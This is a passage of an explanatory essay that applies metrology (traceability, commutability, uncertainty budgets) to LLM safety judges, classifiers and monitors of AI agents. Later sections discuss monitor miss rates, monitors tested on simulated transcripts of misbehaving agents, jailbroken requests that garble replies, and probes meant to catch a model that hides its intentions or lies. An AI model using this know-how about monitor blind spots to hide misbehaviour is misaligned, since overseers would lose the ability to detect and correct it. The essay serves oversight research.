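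A formal comparison in 2006, in which 21 laboratories measured the same resistors, did not reveal the error. NPL's readings of the 1,000-megohm resistor scattered more than usual, so it reported an uncertainty of about 4 ppm. Less scattered readings would not have helped much, because the best of the other laboratories had an uncertainty of 3.8 ppm and most had 10 ppm or more.

The discovery came by accident, after PTB, the German institute, sent NPL a new amplifier for tiny currents in early 2015 to test whether its calibration survived transport. NPL's values were about 1.5 ppm lower than PTB's on both of the amplifier's independent channels. The amplifier could have caused this only if both channels had shifted on the way to Britain and shifted back on the way home. NPL's staff suspected their own reference instead, and found the fault within days.

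NPL had documented its chain throughout, which did not prevent the mistake but did make it repairable. Because NPL had kept the raw readings separate from the analysis, it could recompute all 93 affected calibrations and write to the 17 customers. None of them considered the error a problem, since most needed far less accuracy than NPL offered. Giblin and colleagues recommend that the uncertainty an institute claims be at least ten times smaller than the uncertainty its customers need.

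Occasionally a reading was off by more than 10 ppm, and staff rejected it, reset the equipment and measured again. Dirt on the switch contacts caused these readings by increasing the same stray resistance, so anyone who had investigated one could have found the error years earlier. A team that discards a labeller's odd verdicts as noise could miss an underlying error in the same way.

PTB could expose the error because it had its own way of establishing the ohm. A safety team that wants the same kind of check needs somebody else with an independent way of establishing what counts as "harmful", and it is not obvious what that would be based on.

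### The chain behind a safety classifier

Suppose a company's classifier flags a reply. The company trained the classifier on labels from an LLM judge, checked the judge against a set of replies labelled by people, and gave those people a written policy. Starting from the verdict, the chain looks like this:

| Link | What the record should contain | Uncertainty that enters | How it can break |
|---|---|---|---|
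| Classifier's verdict, compared with the judge's labels | Versions of both models, the judge's prompt, the threshold, error rates on replies kept out of training | How often the classifier departs from the judge | The company changes the judge's prompt but keeps the old classifier |
| Judge's labels, compared with the human-labelled set | Source of the replies, sensitivity and specificity with intervals | The judge's error rates, known only from a limited number of labels | The set contains replies from an older model |
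| Human labels, compared with the policy | Instructions, number of labellers per reply, share of labels that the policy's authors would overturn | Slips, and defensible differences in reading | Nobody compares the labels with the policy |
| Written policy | Version, date, worked examples, who settles doubtful cases | Definitional uncertainty | The company revises the policy but keeps the old labels |

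Software teams often call data traceable when they can look up who labelled each item and when. ISO/IEC mention this sense of the word and prefer the full term "metrological traceability" for their own sense where the two might be confused. Even a complete record of names and dates doesn't establish metrological traceability if it has no error rates, because a reader can't tell how far the verdict may be from what the policy requires.

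Even when a company knows all the error rates, combining them is harder than in the brewer's case. Suppose the classifier disagrees with the judge on 5% of replies, the judge disagrees with the human labels on 10%, and the human labels depart from the policy on 5%. If the disagreements all fall on different replies, the classifier is wrong on 20% of replies. If they are unrelated, it is wrong on about 18%. In the best case, they cancel exactly and it is never wrong. A company that advertises "95% agreement" based only on how often the classifier agrees with the judge could have a classifier that follows its policy anywhere from 80% to 100% of the time.

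The best case is unlikely because a classifier trained on a judge's labels also learns the judge's consistent mistakes, and comparing the two cannot reveal a mistake they share. If the judge treats every question about medication as an attempt at poisoning, the classifier will too, and the 5% will look as good as before.

The link between the judge and the human-labelled set is probably the one most likely to fail unnoticed. Human labels are expensive, so teams have good reason to reuse them, but the models whose replies the judge evaluates keep changing.

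### Chains that end in an agreement

The top of the classifier's chain is a policy that some people agreed on. Harmfulness has no physical standard, so one may doubt whether this counts as traceability. Laboratory medicine has faced the same doubt, because doctors depend on tests for substances too complex to tie to a unit.

The international standard ISO 17511 covers how makers of medical tests assign values to calibration samples. According to JCTLM (2021), the joint committee for traceability in this field, results should trace back to the International System of Units whenever possible, and the standard provides other chains for when this isn't possible. *The six Traceability Models of ISO 17511:2020* (Theodorsson, 2022) sets out the chains in order of the references available. In the strongest chain, a metrology institute weighs a purified substance, and a series of calibrations passes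 the value down to the hospital's machine. No pure reference exists for an enzyme's activity. The activity depends on the test conditions, so its definition includes an internationally agreed procedure.

Further down, the reference is a convention. The World Health Organization (WHO) distributes ampoules of chorionic gonadotrophin, the hormone that pregnancy tests detect, and assigned 650 International Units to each ampoule of its fourth standard. Where no suitable ampoule exists, manufacturers can follow an agreed protocol for making their results agree with each other. Where there is no protocol either, a manufacturer may trace its results to its own reference samples, to which it has assigned arbitrary values. A company's private set of human labels most resembles this last case.

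Defenders of the analogy can point out that metrologists accept conventions at the top of a chain. The third edition of the vocabulary allows the reference to be a procedure or a standard as well as a unit, and until 2019 the kilogram was defined as the mass of one metal cylinder kept near Paris. A convention can even have unclear origins. According to *Establishment of a WHO Reference Reagent for anti-Mullerian hormone*, this is true of the "nanogram" in which laboratories report a fertility hormone, and manufacturers passed that unit from one test to the next by comparing blood samples. Doctors still use the result to calculate the dose of a fertility drug, which presumably works because the dosing rule was based on the same scale.

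Labelled texts also have an advantage over ampoules. WHO has to freeze-dry its material and will eventually run out of it, while anyone can copy a text exactly and for nothing. (The copies bring a problem of their own, because a published set can end up in a model's training data.)

One argument against the analogy is that labelling replies requires much more agreement than measuring a hormone. For the hormone, people agree once, on the content of an ampoule. After that, they can rely on a chemical reaction, because a blood sample with more of the hormone reacts more strongly whoever runs the test. No reaction connects a new reply with the replies already labelled, so people have to judge each new reply afresh or trust a model to predict what they would have said. They therefore have to agree on the verdicts as well as the scale.

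Results that agree can also share an error, which comparing them with each other won't reveal. *Thyroid Stimulating Hormone and Thyroid Hormones (Triiodothyronine and Thyroxine)*, a review commissioned by the American Thyroid Association, reports that results for thyroid-stimulating hormone (TSH), a common blood measurement, can differ by up to 50% depending on the test used. The figure comes from a comparison of tests from 13 manufacturers, in which the reference value for TSH was the average of all the tests after trimming the extremes. If most of the tests shared an error, the average would contain it. Schemes that check the quality of medical laboratories can have the same problem. *Experiences and challenges for EQA providers in assessing the commutability* explains that they score a laboratory either against the consensus of the participants or, where a reference procedure exists, against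 a value from that procedure. Only scoring against a reference procedure can show that all the laboratories are off by the same amount. Taking a majority vote among labellers or judges is like scoring against the consensus.

These objections limit what a chain ending in human agreement can support, but such a chain is still useful. A company could truthfully report that its verdicts trace to the labels that a named panel gave under version 4 of its policy, with stated error rates. It could then compare this year's flag rate with last year's, but not with a competitor's, because the competitor's chain ends in a different policy and panel. The third of the five conditions requires a reference that other people share, so a private label set fails it, though a set that several companies and an outside body adopted could meet it.

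A company with a private reference set can still learn from medical practice. According to Theodorsson, manufacturers that use their own reference must describe the measurand and the known influence quantities in enough detail that someone can select equivalent samples for the next batch. They must also have written steps for keeping the assigned values consistent from batch to batch. Often they carry over some samples from the old batch to transfer its values to the new one.

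A safety team can do the same when it replaces its labels. Suppose last year's labellers called 12% of replies harmful and this year's labellers call 18% of new replies harmful. The replies may have got worse, or the labellers may be stricter. If this year's labellers also label 500 of last year's replies without seeing the old labels, and call 17% of them harmful, most of the rise comes from stricter labelling.

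### When the reference misleads

A traceability chain can produce wrong results even when it is complete and every value in it is correct. Cytomegalovirus endangers transplant patients, and doctors start treatment when its concentration in the blood passes a threshold. WHO supplies freeze-dried virus as a conventional standard. In *Commutability of Cytomegalovirus WHO International Standard in Different Matrices* (2016), Jones, Webb and colleagues diluted this standard in plasma (the liquid part of blood) and in whole blood, and measured both with the same commercial test. The measured concentration was about 2.5 times lower in whole blood. When they diluted samples from 20 patients in the same two ways, the results hardly differed between plasma and whole blood.

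The whole blood affected the standard but not the patients' virus. A laboratory that calibrated its test with the standard in whole blood would adjust for a loss that doesn't occur in patients' samples, and would report virus levels about 2.5 times too high. The standard's instructions recommended diluting it in the material that the laboratory tests, so a careful user could easily have made this mistake. Jones and colleagues calibrated the test with the standard in plasma instead.

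Metrologists call a reference sample commutable if it behaves like routine samples. Linsinger, Auclair and Deprez (2025), in *Commutability study on three CRMs evaluating their suitability for calibration*, explain that the same amount of the measurand must produce the same response in the reference as in a routine sample. They stress that commutability depends on the measurement procedures as well as the reference. A reference is commutable for a particular pair of procedures, typically the slow, accurate one that assigned its value and the fast one a hospital uses every day. *Comparability of thyroid-stimulating hormone immunoassays using fresh frozen human sera* examined two control materials for TSH tests in China and found them commutable for three of seven combinations of tests by one criterion and for five of seven by another.

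For an oversight signal, the slow procedure is careful human labelling, the fast one is the judge or classifier, and the reference samples are the texts in the test set. The test set is commutable for these two procedures if the judge makes the same kinds of error, at the same rates, on the test set as on the replies it will score in use. In the earlier biology comparison, Qwen's answers did not meet this requirement as a reference for Gemma's, although every label on them came from an answer key.

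A shared name doesn't make results interchangeable either. *Metrological and Algorithmic Traceability of Machine Learning in Laboratory Medicine* warns that a model trained on results from one laboratory method may lose accuracy on results from another, even when both methods use the same substance name and unit.

### Judges outside their test sets

In March 2026, *A Coin Flip for Safety* reported what looks like a severe failure of commutability. Earlier work had found that safety judges agreed closely with people on standard test sets. But researchers mostly use these judges to find out whether a model can be pushed into harmful answers, and the replies in that work differ from those in the test sets. The paper names three kinds of change: model shift, because the model under test may be new; attack shift, because the request may have been altered to get past refusals, which can garble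 the reply; and data shift, because some topics are harder to judge than others.

The researchers drew 100 harmful requests at random from HarmBench, a public benchmark, and put them to four open models of different sizes. They used five methods, ranging from simply asking to altering the request automatically. A first judge, StrongREJECT, scored every reply. People then labelled only replies that StrongREJECT had flagged, on a scale from 1 (clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), where 3 or more counted as harmful. Four other judges, all from 2024, classified the same replies.

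The paper gives the sample size as 6,642 in most places and 6,442 in one. The first figure is right, because the 2,370 replies the researchers labelled themselves and the 4,272 supplied by a labelling company add up to 6,642. The paper also swaps two percentages. It reports the 1,437 harmful replies as 78% of the sample and the 5,205 harmless ones as 22%, but 1,437 is 22% of 6,642. The reported distribution of ratings confirms this, since the counts fall from level 1 to level 5. So people found harm in only about one in five of the replies that the first judge had flagged.

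For the main comparison, the researchers took a subset of 2,746 replies with equal numbers of harmful and harmless ones for every combination of model and method. A judge that guessed at random would get 50% right. The paper reports the four judges' average accuracy as 57% in the text and 53% in a caption. On a balanced set, an accuracy of 54% means that sensitivity and specificity add up to only 1.08, so the correction formula has to divide by a slope of 0.08.

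Changing the threshold would not have made the judges reliable. On replies from Llama 3.1 8B, one of them, JailJudge, scored a random harmful reply above a random harmless one 48% to 64% of the time, depending on the method, where 50% is chance. Polling several judges did not help much either, and it has the same weakness as averaging TSH blood tests. On some requests the judges were nearly unanimous and mostly wrong, and when three of them misjudged a reply, the fourth usually did too.

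The errors also changed conclusions. In one comparison, the method that seemed best at extracting harmful replies based on the judge's flags was the worst once the researchers multiplied its success rate by the share of flags that were right.

The decision to label only flagged replies affects how much of this is a failure of commutability. The decision was reasonable, because most replies were plain refusals and labelling thousands of them would have used up the budget. But the resulting sample leaves out the easy cases and contains many harmless replies that the first judge wrongly flagged, and similar judges are likely to make the same mistakes. For example, the first judge might flag 600 of 10,000 replies, and a second judge might get half of those 600 right and 99% of the rest. Labelling only the flagged replies would then lower the second judge's measured accuracy from 96% to 50%, which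 is no better than a coin flip.

No one labeled the replies that the first judge passed, so the researchers could correct success rates for false alarms but not for misses.

Differences within the flagged replies are better evidence of shift, since the same selection applied to all of them. On replies to plain requests, the HarmBench judge was right 45% of the time for Llama 3.1 8B and 58% for the 27-billion-parameter Gemma. One gap of this size could be chance, because some combinations of model and method had only about 105 labelled replies. But the paper reports similar variation across methods, models and topics, which is unlikely to be all noise. When the researchers kept only the 41 requests that the judges had handled best, average accuracy rose to 70%, though part of that rise must come from choosing the requests after seeing the results.

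The labels can be traced through a short, documented chain. Labellers from the company had to pass a quiz of ten examples, and the researchers reviewed 90 of their labels and agreed with 95% of them on whether the reply was harmful. Because the researchers reviewed so few, the true agreement rate could be between about 88% and 98%. Even the low end is far too high for labelling errors to explain judge accuracy near 50%. The definition of a harmful reply may explain more, since the labellers marked attempted compliance, like the engineer with the faulty bomb recipe, and some judges may have been trained to detect something else.

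*A Coin Flip for Safety* therefore gives good reason to distrust both a judge's flags in this kind of testing and agreement between judges as a check. It is weaker evidence about how often judges err on ordinary traffic, and newer judges may do better.

Medical laboratories have a more direct way to test whether a reference set is commutable. They run both procedures on the reference and on a batch of fresh patient samples, then compare the difference between the procedures in the two groups. They decide beforehand how large a discrepancy they will accept. To do the same for a judge, a team would have the same people label the old test set and a random sample of the new model's replies, including replies no judge had flagged, and then compare the judge's error rates on the two sets.

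Such a test needs many samples. Linsinger and colleagues compared three reference materials for metals in blood with 42 blood samples, and most of their results were inconclusive. If a judge's false-alarm rate is about 5%, a team needs roughly 400 harmless replies from each source to rule out a difference of more than three percentage points, even if the two observed rates are identical.

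## Stating the uncertainty of an LLM judge or monitor

Most of the margins calculated so far reflect the uncertainty from scoring or labeling only a sample of replies. A judge's result also depends on the wording of its instructions, the model that does the judging, and sometimes the day. These are influence quantities, like the resistance of the brewer's wires, and a stated uncertainty has to include their effects.

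Piano describes the usual procedure. The metrologist defines the measurand, picks a method, and lists everything that could change the result, including the instrument, its surroundings, the operator and the object being measured. She corrects for the effects whose size she knows and estimates a standard deviation for each one that remains. Some of these estimates come from repeated measurements (Type A) and the rest from other knowledge (Type B). Metrologists call the finished list an uncertainty budget.

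### A budget in percentage points

Suppose a judge flags 12.0% of a random sample of 1,650 replies, and the operator wants to state the flag rate for the whole month. An invented budget might look like this:

| Source | How the operator evaluates it | Standard uncertainty (points) | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling of replies | Type A: √(0.12 × 0.88 / 1,650) | 0.8 | 0.64 |
| Prompt wording | Type A: five wordings of the same instructions give 10.1%, 11.1%, 12.0%, 12.9% and 13.9% | 1.5 | 2.25 |
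| Choice of judge model | Type B: in an earlier project, comparable judges strayed up to 3.5 points from their average | 2.0 | 4.00 |
| Repeat runs | Type A: the same judge and prompt, rerun on ten different days | 0.5 | 0.25 |

For the judge model, the operator knows only the limits. If every value within 3.5 points of the average is equally likely, the standard deviation is 3.5/√3, or 2.0. Combining the four sources gives

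u = √(0.64 + 2.25 + 4.00 + 0.25) = √7.14 = 2.7

Doubling the unrounded figure gives an interval of ±5.3 points. From sampling alone, the operator would have reported ±1.6.

Scoring a hundred times as many replies would shrink the sampling term to 0.08, and an operator who counted only that term would report ±0.16. The full interval would still be ±5.1, because scoring more replies doesn't reduce the uncertainty from the wording or the judge.

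The sum of squares assumes that the four sources are independent, which could easily be false. If the operator tuned the wording for one judge, a strict judge may tend to get a strict prompt. Piano gives the general formula, which adds a covariance term for each pair of related sources. With a correlation of 0.5 between wording and judge, the extra term is 2 × 0.5 × 1.5 × 2.0 = 3.0, and the interval widens to ±6.4. With a perfect correlation, it would be ±7.2.

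Correlated errors can also make a comparison more precise. Suppose the flag rate falls by four points from one month to the next, and the operator used the same judge and prompt in both months. Their bias affects both figures and cancels in the difference, as long as the judge treats both months' replies alike. The remaining uncertainty comes only from sampling and variation between repeat runs, so the difference has an interval of about ±2.7 points, and the fall is probably real. If the two figures came from different companies with different judges and prompts, the interval would be about ±7.6 points, and a four-point gap would be very weak evidence of a real difference.

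Whether the effects of the judge and the prompt belong in the uncertainty budget depends on how the operator defines the measurand. If it is the share of replies that this model flags with this prompt, they don't belong, and the uncertainty is only ±1.9 points. But hardly anyone wants to know only that share, and a reader who takes the figure as the judgment of any competent judge needs the wider interval of ±5.3 points, which still describes only the flag rate. An estimate of how many replies are harmful would also need the correction for the judge's error rates, with its own uncertainty, and a definition of harm that leaves little room for interpretation.

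### What ordinary confidence intervals omit

Solomon Messing measured these terms for real judges in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (April 2026). The paper treats each score as a sum of effects, including those of the item, the prompt wording and the judge, plus interactions between them. An interaction between item and judge means that the judges disagree about particular items, even if they flag the same number overall.

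For the safety experiment, Messing took 36 prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark, and collected answers from four models. Excluding three refusals left 141 items. Three judges (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5) classified every item as safe or unsafe, using five wordings of the instructions and three temperatures (a setting that controls how random a model's output is). Each combination was repeated eight times, giving 50,760 verdicts for about $12.

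The interaction between item and judge accounted for 43.9% of the variance, while wording and temperature each contributed less than 5%. The judges agreed on most items and called about 94% safe, but they disagreed about borderline cases, such as whether a refusal was adequate. A team that spends weeks refining its prompt is therefore probably working on one of the smaller sources of variance. The figure for wording is a lower bound, however, because a language model wrote the rephrasings, and they may resemble each other more than instructions from different people would.

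The 43.9% depends on the statistical model and the choice of judges. Messing analysed the safe/unsafe verdicts as if they were ordinary numbers. A model better suited to yes/no data gives 87% for the same interaction. In a separate check, the share was 23.8% for the original three judges and 60.6% for three stronger ones (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6). Using stronger judges did not eliminate the disagreement. The ranking of the sources seems safer to apply to another project than any of the percentages.

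A large share of the variance in single verdicts need not dominate the uncertainty of an average. With N items, V wordings, M judges and R repeats, the variance of the average is roughly

item/N + wording/V + (item × judge)/(N·M) + (wording × judge)/(V·M) + … + residual/(N·V·M·R)

Here each name stands for that source's variance. Terms with N in the denominator, including the interaction between item and judge, shrink as the team adds items, but the terms for wording do not. In the safety experiment, doubling the items would cut the variance of the average by 38.7%. If every term shrank with N, the variance would fall by half, so about 23% of it must come from terms that more items can't reduce.

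The ordinary standard error, computed from one judge and one prompt, was 43% too small in the safety experiment, so a reported ±2 points should have been about ±3.5. Its 95% intervals contained the target value 80% of the time, compared with 93% for Messing's. When judges rated political ideology on a five-point scale, the ordinary intervals' coverage fell to 49%. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions with known answers, the ordinary standard error was 57% too small. Its intervals still covered each model's average 93% of the time because wording mattered little for two of the three models, but they were too narrow for ranking models with similar scores.

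Messing also calculated that running each combination of three judges and three wordings once multiplies the number of calls by nine and cuts the standard error by 49%. The full set of 50,760 calls would cut it by only another 3%. Rerunning the same judge with the same prompt is usually the least useful way to spend money, but people may do it because it is the easiest.

Developers can exploit unstated uncertainty. If a team tries several configurations and reports the most flattering result, the expected gain is that of the largest of several random draws, about 1.5 standard deviations for ten draws from a normal distribution. The operator with the invented budget could try ten wordings and publish the lowest flag rate, about 9.7% instead of 12%, with no change in the replies. Averaging over wordings and judges reduces the variation a team can exploit. In Messing's simulation, using five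 wordings and three judges cut the advantage of picking the best of ten by 46%.

A comparison with human raters suggests that averaging also improves accuracy somewhat. Nine raters had judged whether 50 texts about state institutions favoured one country over another. Messing compared their majority verdicts with those of 45 configurations of judge, wording and temperature. Single configurations matched the majority on 66% to 84% of texts, with a mean of 76.3%, and averaging over judges and temperatures reached 80%. The configurations tended to be wrong more often on texts where they disagreed more (variance and accuracy had a correlation of −0.68), so disagreement is an easy way to find verdicts that a person should check. Disagreement can't reveal a bias that all the judges share, and Messing notes that averaging doesn't remove one either.

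### Sources that nobody listed

An uncertainty budget can include only the influences that somebody thought of. Metrologists call the uncertainty from all other influences dark uncertainty, because it shows up only when they compare results that should agree. *Titanic overconfidence* (Dixson, Pintar and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from chip manufacturing, where an industry roadmap sets a target of measuring the width of tiny lines to within 0.17 nanometres by combining several methods.

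Dixson and colleagues at NIST reanalysed measurements of lines about 13 nanometres wide, taken with two kinds of electron microscope and with X-ray scattering. The results differed by more than their stated uncertainties could easily explain. Combining them with an allowance for unknown extra variation between methods gives an uncertainty of ±0.8 nanometres. Assuming instead that all three methods measure the same width without bias, so that any differences are due to chance, makes the uncertainty look up to five times smaller.

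If three judges flag 8%, 12% and 16% of the same traffic, each with a standard error of 0.8 points, the average is 12%. An operator who treats the differences as chance would give that average a standard error of 0.8/√3 = 0.46, or ±0.9 points. But figures with a standard error of 0.8 should not lie four points apart. Their actual standard deviation is 4, so the average has a standard error of 4/√3 = 2.3, or ±4.6 points, and with only three judges the interval should be wider still. The scatter shows that something the 0.8-point standard error leaves out is affecting the judges, but it doesn't identify the cause.

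Sometimes methods disagree because they differ in the measurand, the quantity being measured. Dixson and colleagues note that a line with sloping sides has different widths at the top and bottom, and that different methods respond to different parts of it. Three judges that flag 8%, 12% and 16% may likewise be applying different definitions of harm. Comparing methods doesn't reveal an influence common to all of them, such as an error that all the hormone tests share.

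### Modelling the grader along with the result

Some influences can be suspected in advance of pushing a judge's scores in a particular direction. For instance, judges tend to favour long answers or answers from their own model family. A team that can estimate such a bias should correct for it and include only the uncertainty of the correction in the budget, as the brewer does with a known wire resistance.

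The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates AI models, has published a way to do this. *Skewed Score* (2025) sets out the statistics, and AISI's *LLM judges on trial* explains them for a wider audience. The framework uses generalised linear models, which predict an outcome from a weighted sum of factors. For a pass/fail grade, the sum could be

ln(P / (1 − P)) = β₀ + β₁ × (the grader is an LLM) + β₂ × (model B wrote the answer) + β₃ × (both)

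P is the probability of a pass. The weight β₁ measures how much more lenient the LLM judge is than people, β₂ how much better model B does than model A, and β₃ whether the judge is especially lenient towards B.

Suppose people pass half of each model's answers, so β₀ and β₂ are zero. If β₁ is 0.4 and β₃ is 0.5, the judge passes 60% of A's answers and 71% of B's. A team with only the judge's grades would put B 11 points ahead, even though people find the models equally good. The fitted model attributes this gap to the judge.

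AISI fits these models with Bayesian methods, which give a range of plausible values for each weight. If the range for β₃ is 0.1 to 0.9, the judge's favouritism towards B amounts to about 2 to 19 points, holding the other weights fixed. The framework can also treat individual graders and items as members of a group. The estimate for a grader with few ratings then draws partly on the other graders' ratings, so one odd verdict affects it less.

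Unlike Messing's approach, this one can shift an estimate as well as widen its interval. But it needs human grades on comparable answers, because without them the data can't separate β₁ from β₀, or β₃ from β₂. It estimates how far the judge departs from the human graders, so it doesn't correct the graders' own errors. *Skewed Score* uses simulated data for all its examples, so they show how to run the analysis but not how large these biases are in the judges people use.

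### Repeatable and still wrong

Rerunning an LLM judge can establish its repeatability but not its validity. Metrologists define repeatability as how closely results agree when someone repeats the same procedure on the same object. A judge is valid if its verdict reflects the property that people want to know about. A thermometer stuck at 20 °C is perfectly repeatable because it gives the same reading every time, but that reading doesn't depend on the temperature.

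Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, tested a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, as a judge on 60 pairs of answers that differed in wording but met the same requirements. They showed it each pair in both orders, and in 58 pairs it chose the same position both times. A team that showed the pairs in only one order and reran them a hundred times could have found a very stable preference that came from the position of the answers and had nothing to do with their content.

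Usami and colleagues' main test gives a judge two identical answers. The judge should call a tie, so any preference is an error, and nobody has to label the answers. They call such a preference dark current, after the small current that a light sensor produces in darkness. The term is unrelated to dark uncertainty. They drew 102 tasks from RewardBench 2, a public test set in which each task has a chosen answer and rejected ones. For every task, the judge compared the chosen answer with a copy of itself and, separately, with a rejected answer of similar length. A judge counted as useful if the lower 95% bound on its rate of picking the chosen answer over the rejected one was at least 75%, with ties counted as failures.

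| Judge | Instructions | Preferences between identical answers | Picked the chosen answer | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | neutral | 0 of 102 | 82.4% | 77.9% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | strict | 0 of 102 | 58.8% | 53.9% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | neutral | 0 of 102 | 87.3% | 83.3% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | strict | 0 of 102 | 79.4% | 74.5% |

All four settings had a perfect score of 0 of 102 on identical answers, but both strict ones missed the threshold for usefulness, one of them by half a point. A judge that always answered "tie" would also score 0 of 102, and strict instructions may push a judge toward answering "tie". In an earlier experiment, they stopped Qwen2.5-32B from preferring one of two equally good answers, but they also cut its success on pairs with a small real difference from 94% to 50%, because it called those pairs ties instead.

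With neutral instructions, gpt-oss-120b was useful enough, but it preferred one of two identical answers in 2 of 102 cases. This result doesn't establish whether its rate of false preferences exceeds 5%, the limit that Usami and colleagues had set.

A larger run, with 485 new tasks and another model, passed both tests with both sets of instructions. But on the tasks about following precise instructions, the strict judge picked the chosen answer in only 58 of 154 cases (38%). If every task counted equally, it must have picked it more than 90% of the time on the other tasks to pass overall. The total would have misled an operator who wanted a judge for following precise instructions.

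These results apply to particular configurations. Usami and colleagues define a configuration as the model version, the template that formats its input, the rubric, the text-generation settings, the program that reads the verdict, and the software that serves the model. Changing any of these makes a new judge, so they are a sensible starting list of influence quantities for an uncertainty budget. Usami and colleagues also warn that missing a threshold doesn't prove a judge defective, since the thresholds are working rules, and the labels in RewardBench 2 are not human preferences.

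### A reliability score that describes the test set

Evaluators have begun to borrow reliability statistics from psychology, partly because some of them need only one run and no labels. An example is KR-20, which examiners use to see how consistently the questions in a test rank the people who take it. If K questions have an average correlation r with each other, KR-20 is approximately

K·r / (1 + (K − 1)·r)

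For an LLM judge, checklist items take the place of the questions, and the answers it grades take the place of the people.

In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) tested what KR-20 describes. Zhu constructed 210 short answers to science questions, each with a checklist of ten claims, and so knew in advance which claims each answer contained. Claude Haiku 4.5 produced readable verdicts for 180 of the answers and got 4.72% of the checklist lines wrong. KR-20 was 0.5223 for its verdicts and 0.5231 for the correct verdicts. A judge that made no errors would therefore also have scored 0.52, so that value is not evidence that the judge was poor.

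KR-20 depends mostly on the answers being graded. It is high when they differ widely in quality and low when they are all about equally good, whoever grades them. In simulations that held the judge's error rate at 4.72%, changing how much the answers differed moved KR-20 from 0.01 to 0.68. A judge's mistakes can even raise it. When Zhu scattered errors randomly over the correct verdicts at the real judge's error rates, KR-20 averaged 0.470. The real judge's errors clustered by question and by answer, and this false consistency brought KR-20 back up to 0.522.

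When a study uses one judge with one prompt, neither varies, so the uncertainty they contribute can't be estimated separately from the data. Any Type A evaluation has this limit, because it captures only what changed between repeats. Messing used three judges, so he could measure the disagreement between them.

The dependability index, another statistic in Zhu's test, was between 0.54 and 0.68 even when every verdict was correct. It is therefore not the probability that a pass/fail decision is right, though it is easily mistaken for it. Zhu recommends also computing any such coefficient on correct labels, to see what a perfect judge would score. In one published evaluation, researchers considered models with reliability below 0.7 unfit to judge, although reliability also depends on the samples the models graded.

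Ordinary error rates were far more informative. The judge accepted 10.4% of claims that were missing from an answer and rejected 0.1% of those that were present, so it was lenient. Five of the 130 checklist lines accounted for 25 of its 85 errors, so a team can start by rewriting those lines.

### Monitors with an unknown miss rate

All these methods need results to compare, but for a monitor that reads an AI agent's work as it happens, the most important comparison is usually missing. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026) defines a monitor's miss rate as the share of real misbehaviour it fails to flag, which is one minus the sensitivity. People who read only the flagged sessions can count the cases the monitor caught, but they can't calculate the miss rate because the missed cases are in sessions nobody read.

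Suppose a monitor reads 100,000 sessions and flags 40, and reviewers confirm misbehaviour in 30 of them. The total number of cases is 30 divided by one minus the miss rate:

| Miss rate | Total cases in 100,000 sessions |
|---|---|
| 0% | 30 |
| 50% | 60 |
| 90% | 300 |
| 99% | 3,000 |

If the company doesn't know its miss rate, all of these are compatible with the same 30 confirmed cases. It can say that misbehaviour occurred in at least 30 sessions, but not how often it occurs. A small number of flags is not evidence that the rate is low.

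The higher a monitor's miss rate, the more precisely the company must know that rate to estimate the total equally well. The relative uncertainty of the total is the uncertainty of the miss rate divided by one minus the miss rate. If the miss rate is 50% ± 10 points (one standard deviation), the total is uncertain by 20%. If it is 90% ± 5 points, the total is uncertain by 50%, even though the company knows the miss rate twice as precisely.

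The company could use Type B evaluation, which metrologists use when they lack data. This would formally produce a statement of uncertainty, but the upper end of the interval would come entirely from the company's assumption about the miss rate. If it assumed that every miss rate from 0 to 100% was equally likely, the central 95% interval would run from 31 to 1,200 cases. Somebody who thought miss rates above 80% implausible would get an upper end below 150 from the same 30 cases.

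Companies therefore look for evidence about the miss rate. They can write transcripts of agents misbehaving and count how many the monitor flags, but AISI's *Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading* (2026) reports that the result depends heavily on how testers generate the transcripts. Companies can also check whether the monitor flagged the incidents that employees noticed. However, employees probably notice the obvious ones, which a monitor is also likely to catch.

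OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) describes a system with several automated layers, starting with probes and a model that reviews the agents' work, and ending with a human response. The company evaluates the system by testing it on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, trying to defeat it, and auditing current internal traffic. Layers complicate the uncertainty budget because the miss rate of a single layer is not the miss rate of the system. If three layers each pass on 90% of the real cases they receive, and each receives only what the previous one passed on, about 73% of real cases reach a person, provided that the layers' misses are unrelated.

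Of these checks, only an audit of ordinary traffic gives direct evidence of what the monitor misses in that traffic, and when misbehaviour is rare, the audit takes a lot of reading. Suppose reviewers read 3,000 randomly chosen unflagged sessions and find no misbehaviour. At 95% confidence, the remaining sessions could still contain up to about 100 missed cases, so the miss rate could be anywhere from zero to 77%. To show that it is below 10%, reviewers would have to read about 53,000 sessions without finding a case, which is more than half of the sessions the monitor was supposed to read for them. They would also have to recognise every case of misbehaviour they read.

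## Whether a probe measures a state inside the model

Monitors and LLM judges work from text, and a model that hides its intentions could write text with nothing suspicious in it. A probe reads the model's activations instead. Developers hope it can detect lies there, which would make it the closest thing in AI oversight to a thermometer in a tank. Whether a probe measures a state inside the model depends mostly on the fifth condition, a justified link from the property to the signal.

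### From activations to a score

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each token has its own list of activations at every layer, its activation vector. A linear probe, the simplest kind, takes its weighted sums at one layer, often near the middle. For a reply with n tokens, it computes

s = b + (1/n) Σ w·x_j

where x_j is the activation vector of token j, w is the list of weights, w·x_j is the weighted sum for that token and b is a constant. The formula 1/(1 + e^(−s)) then turns s into a score between 0 and 1, and the probe flags the reply if the score exceeds a threshold.

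Suppose the vectors had only three numbers and the weights were 0.5, −1 and 2. A token with activations (2, 1, 0.5) contributes 1 − 1 + 1 = 1, and one with (4, 1, 1) contributes 2 − 1 + 2 = 3. Their average is 2. With b = −1, s is 1 and the score is 0.73, so a threshold of 0.9 would let this two-token reply pass.

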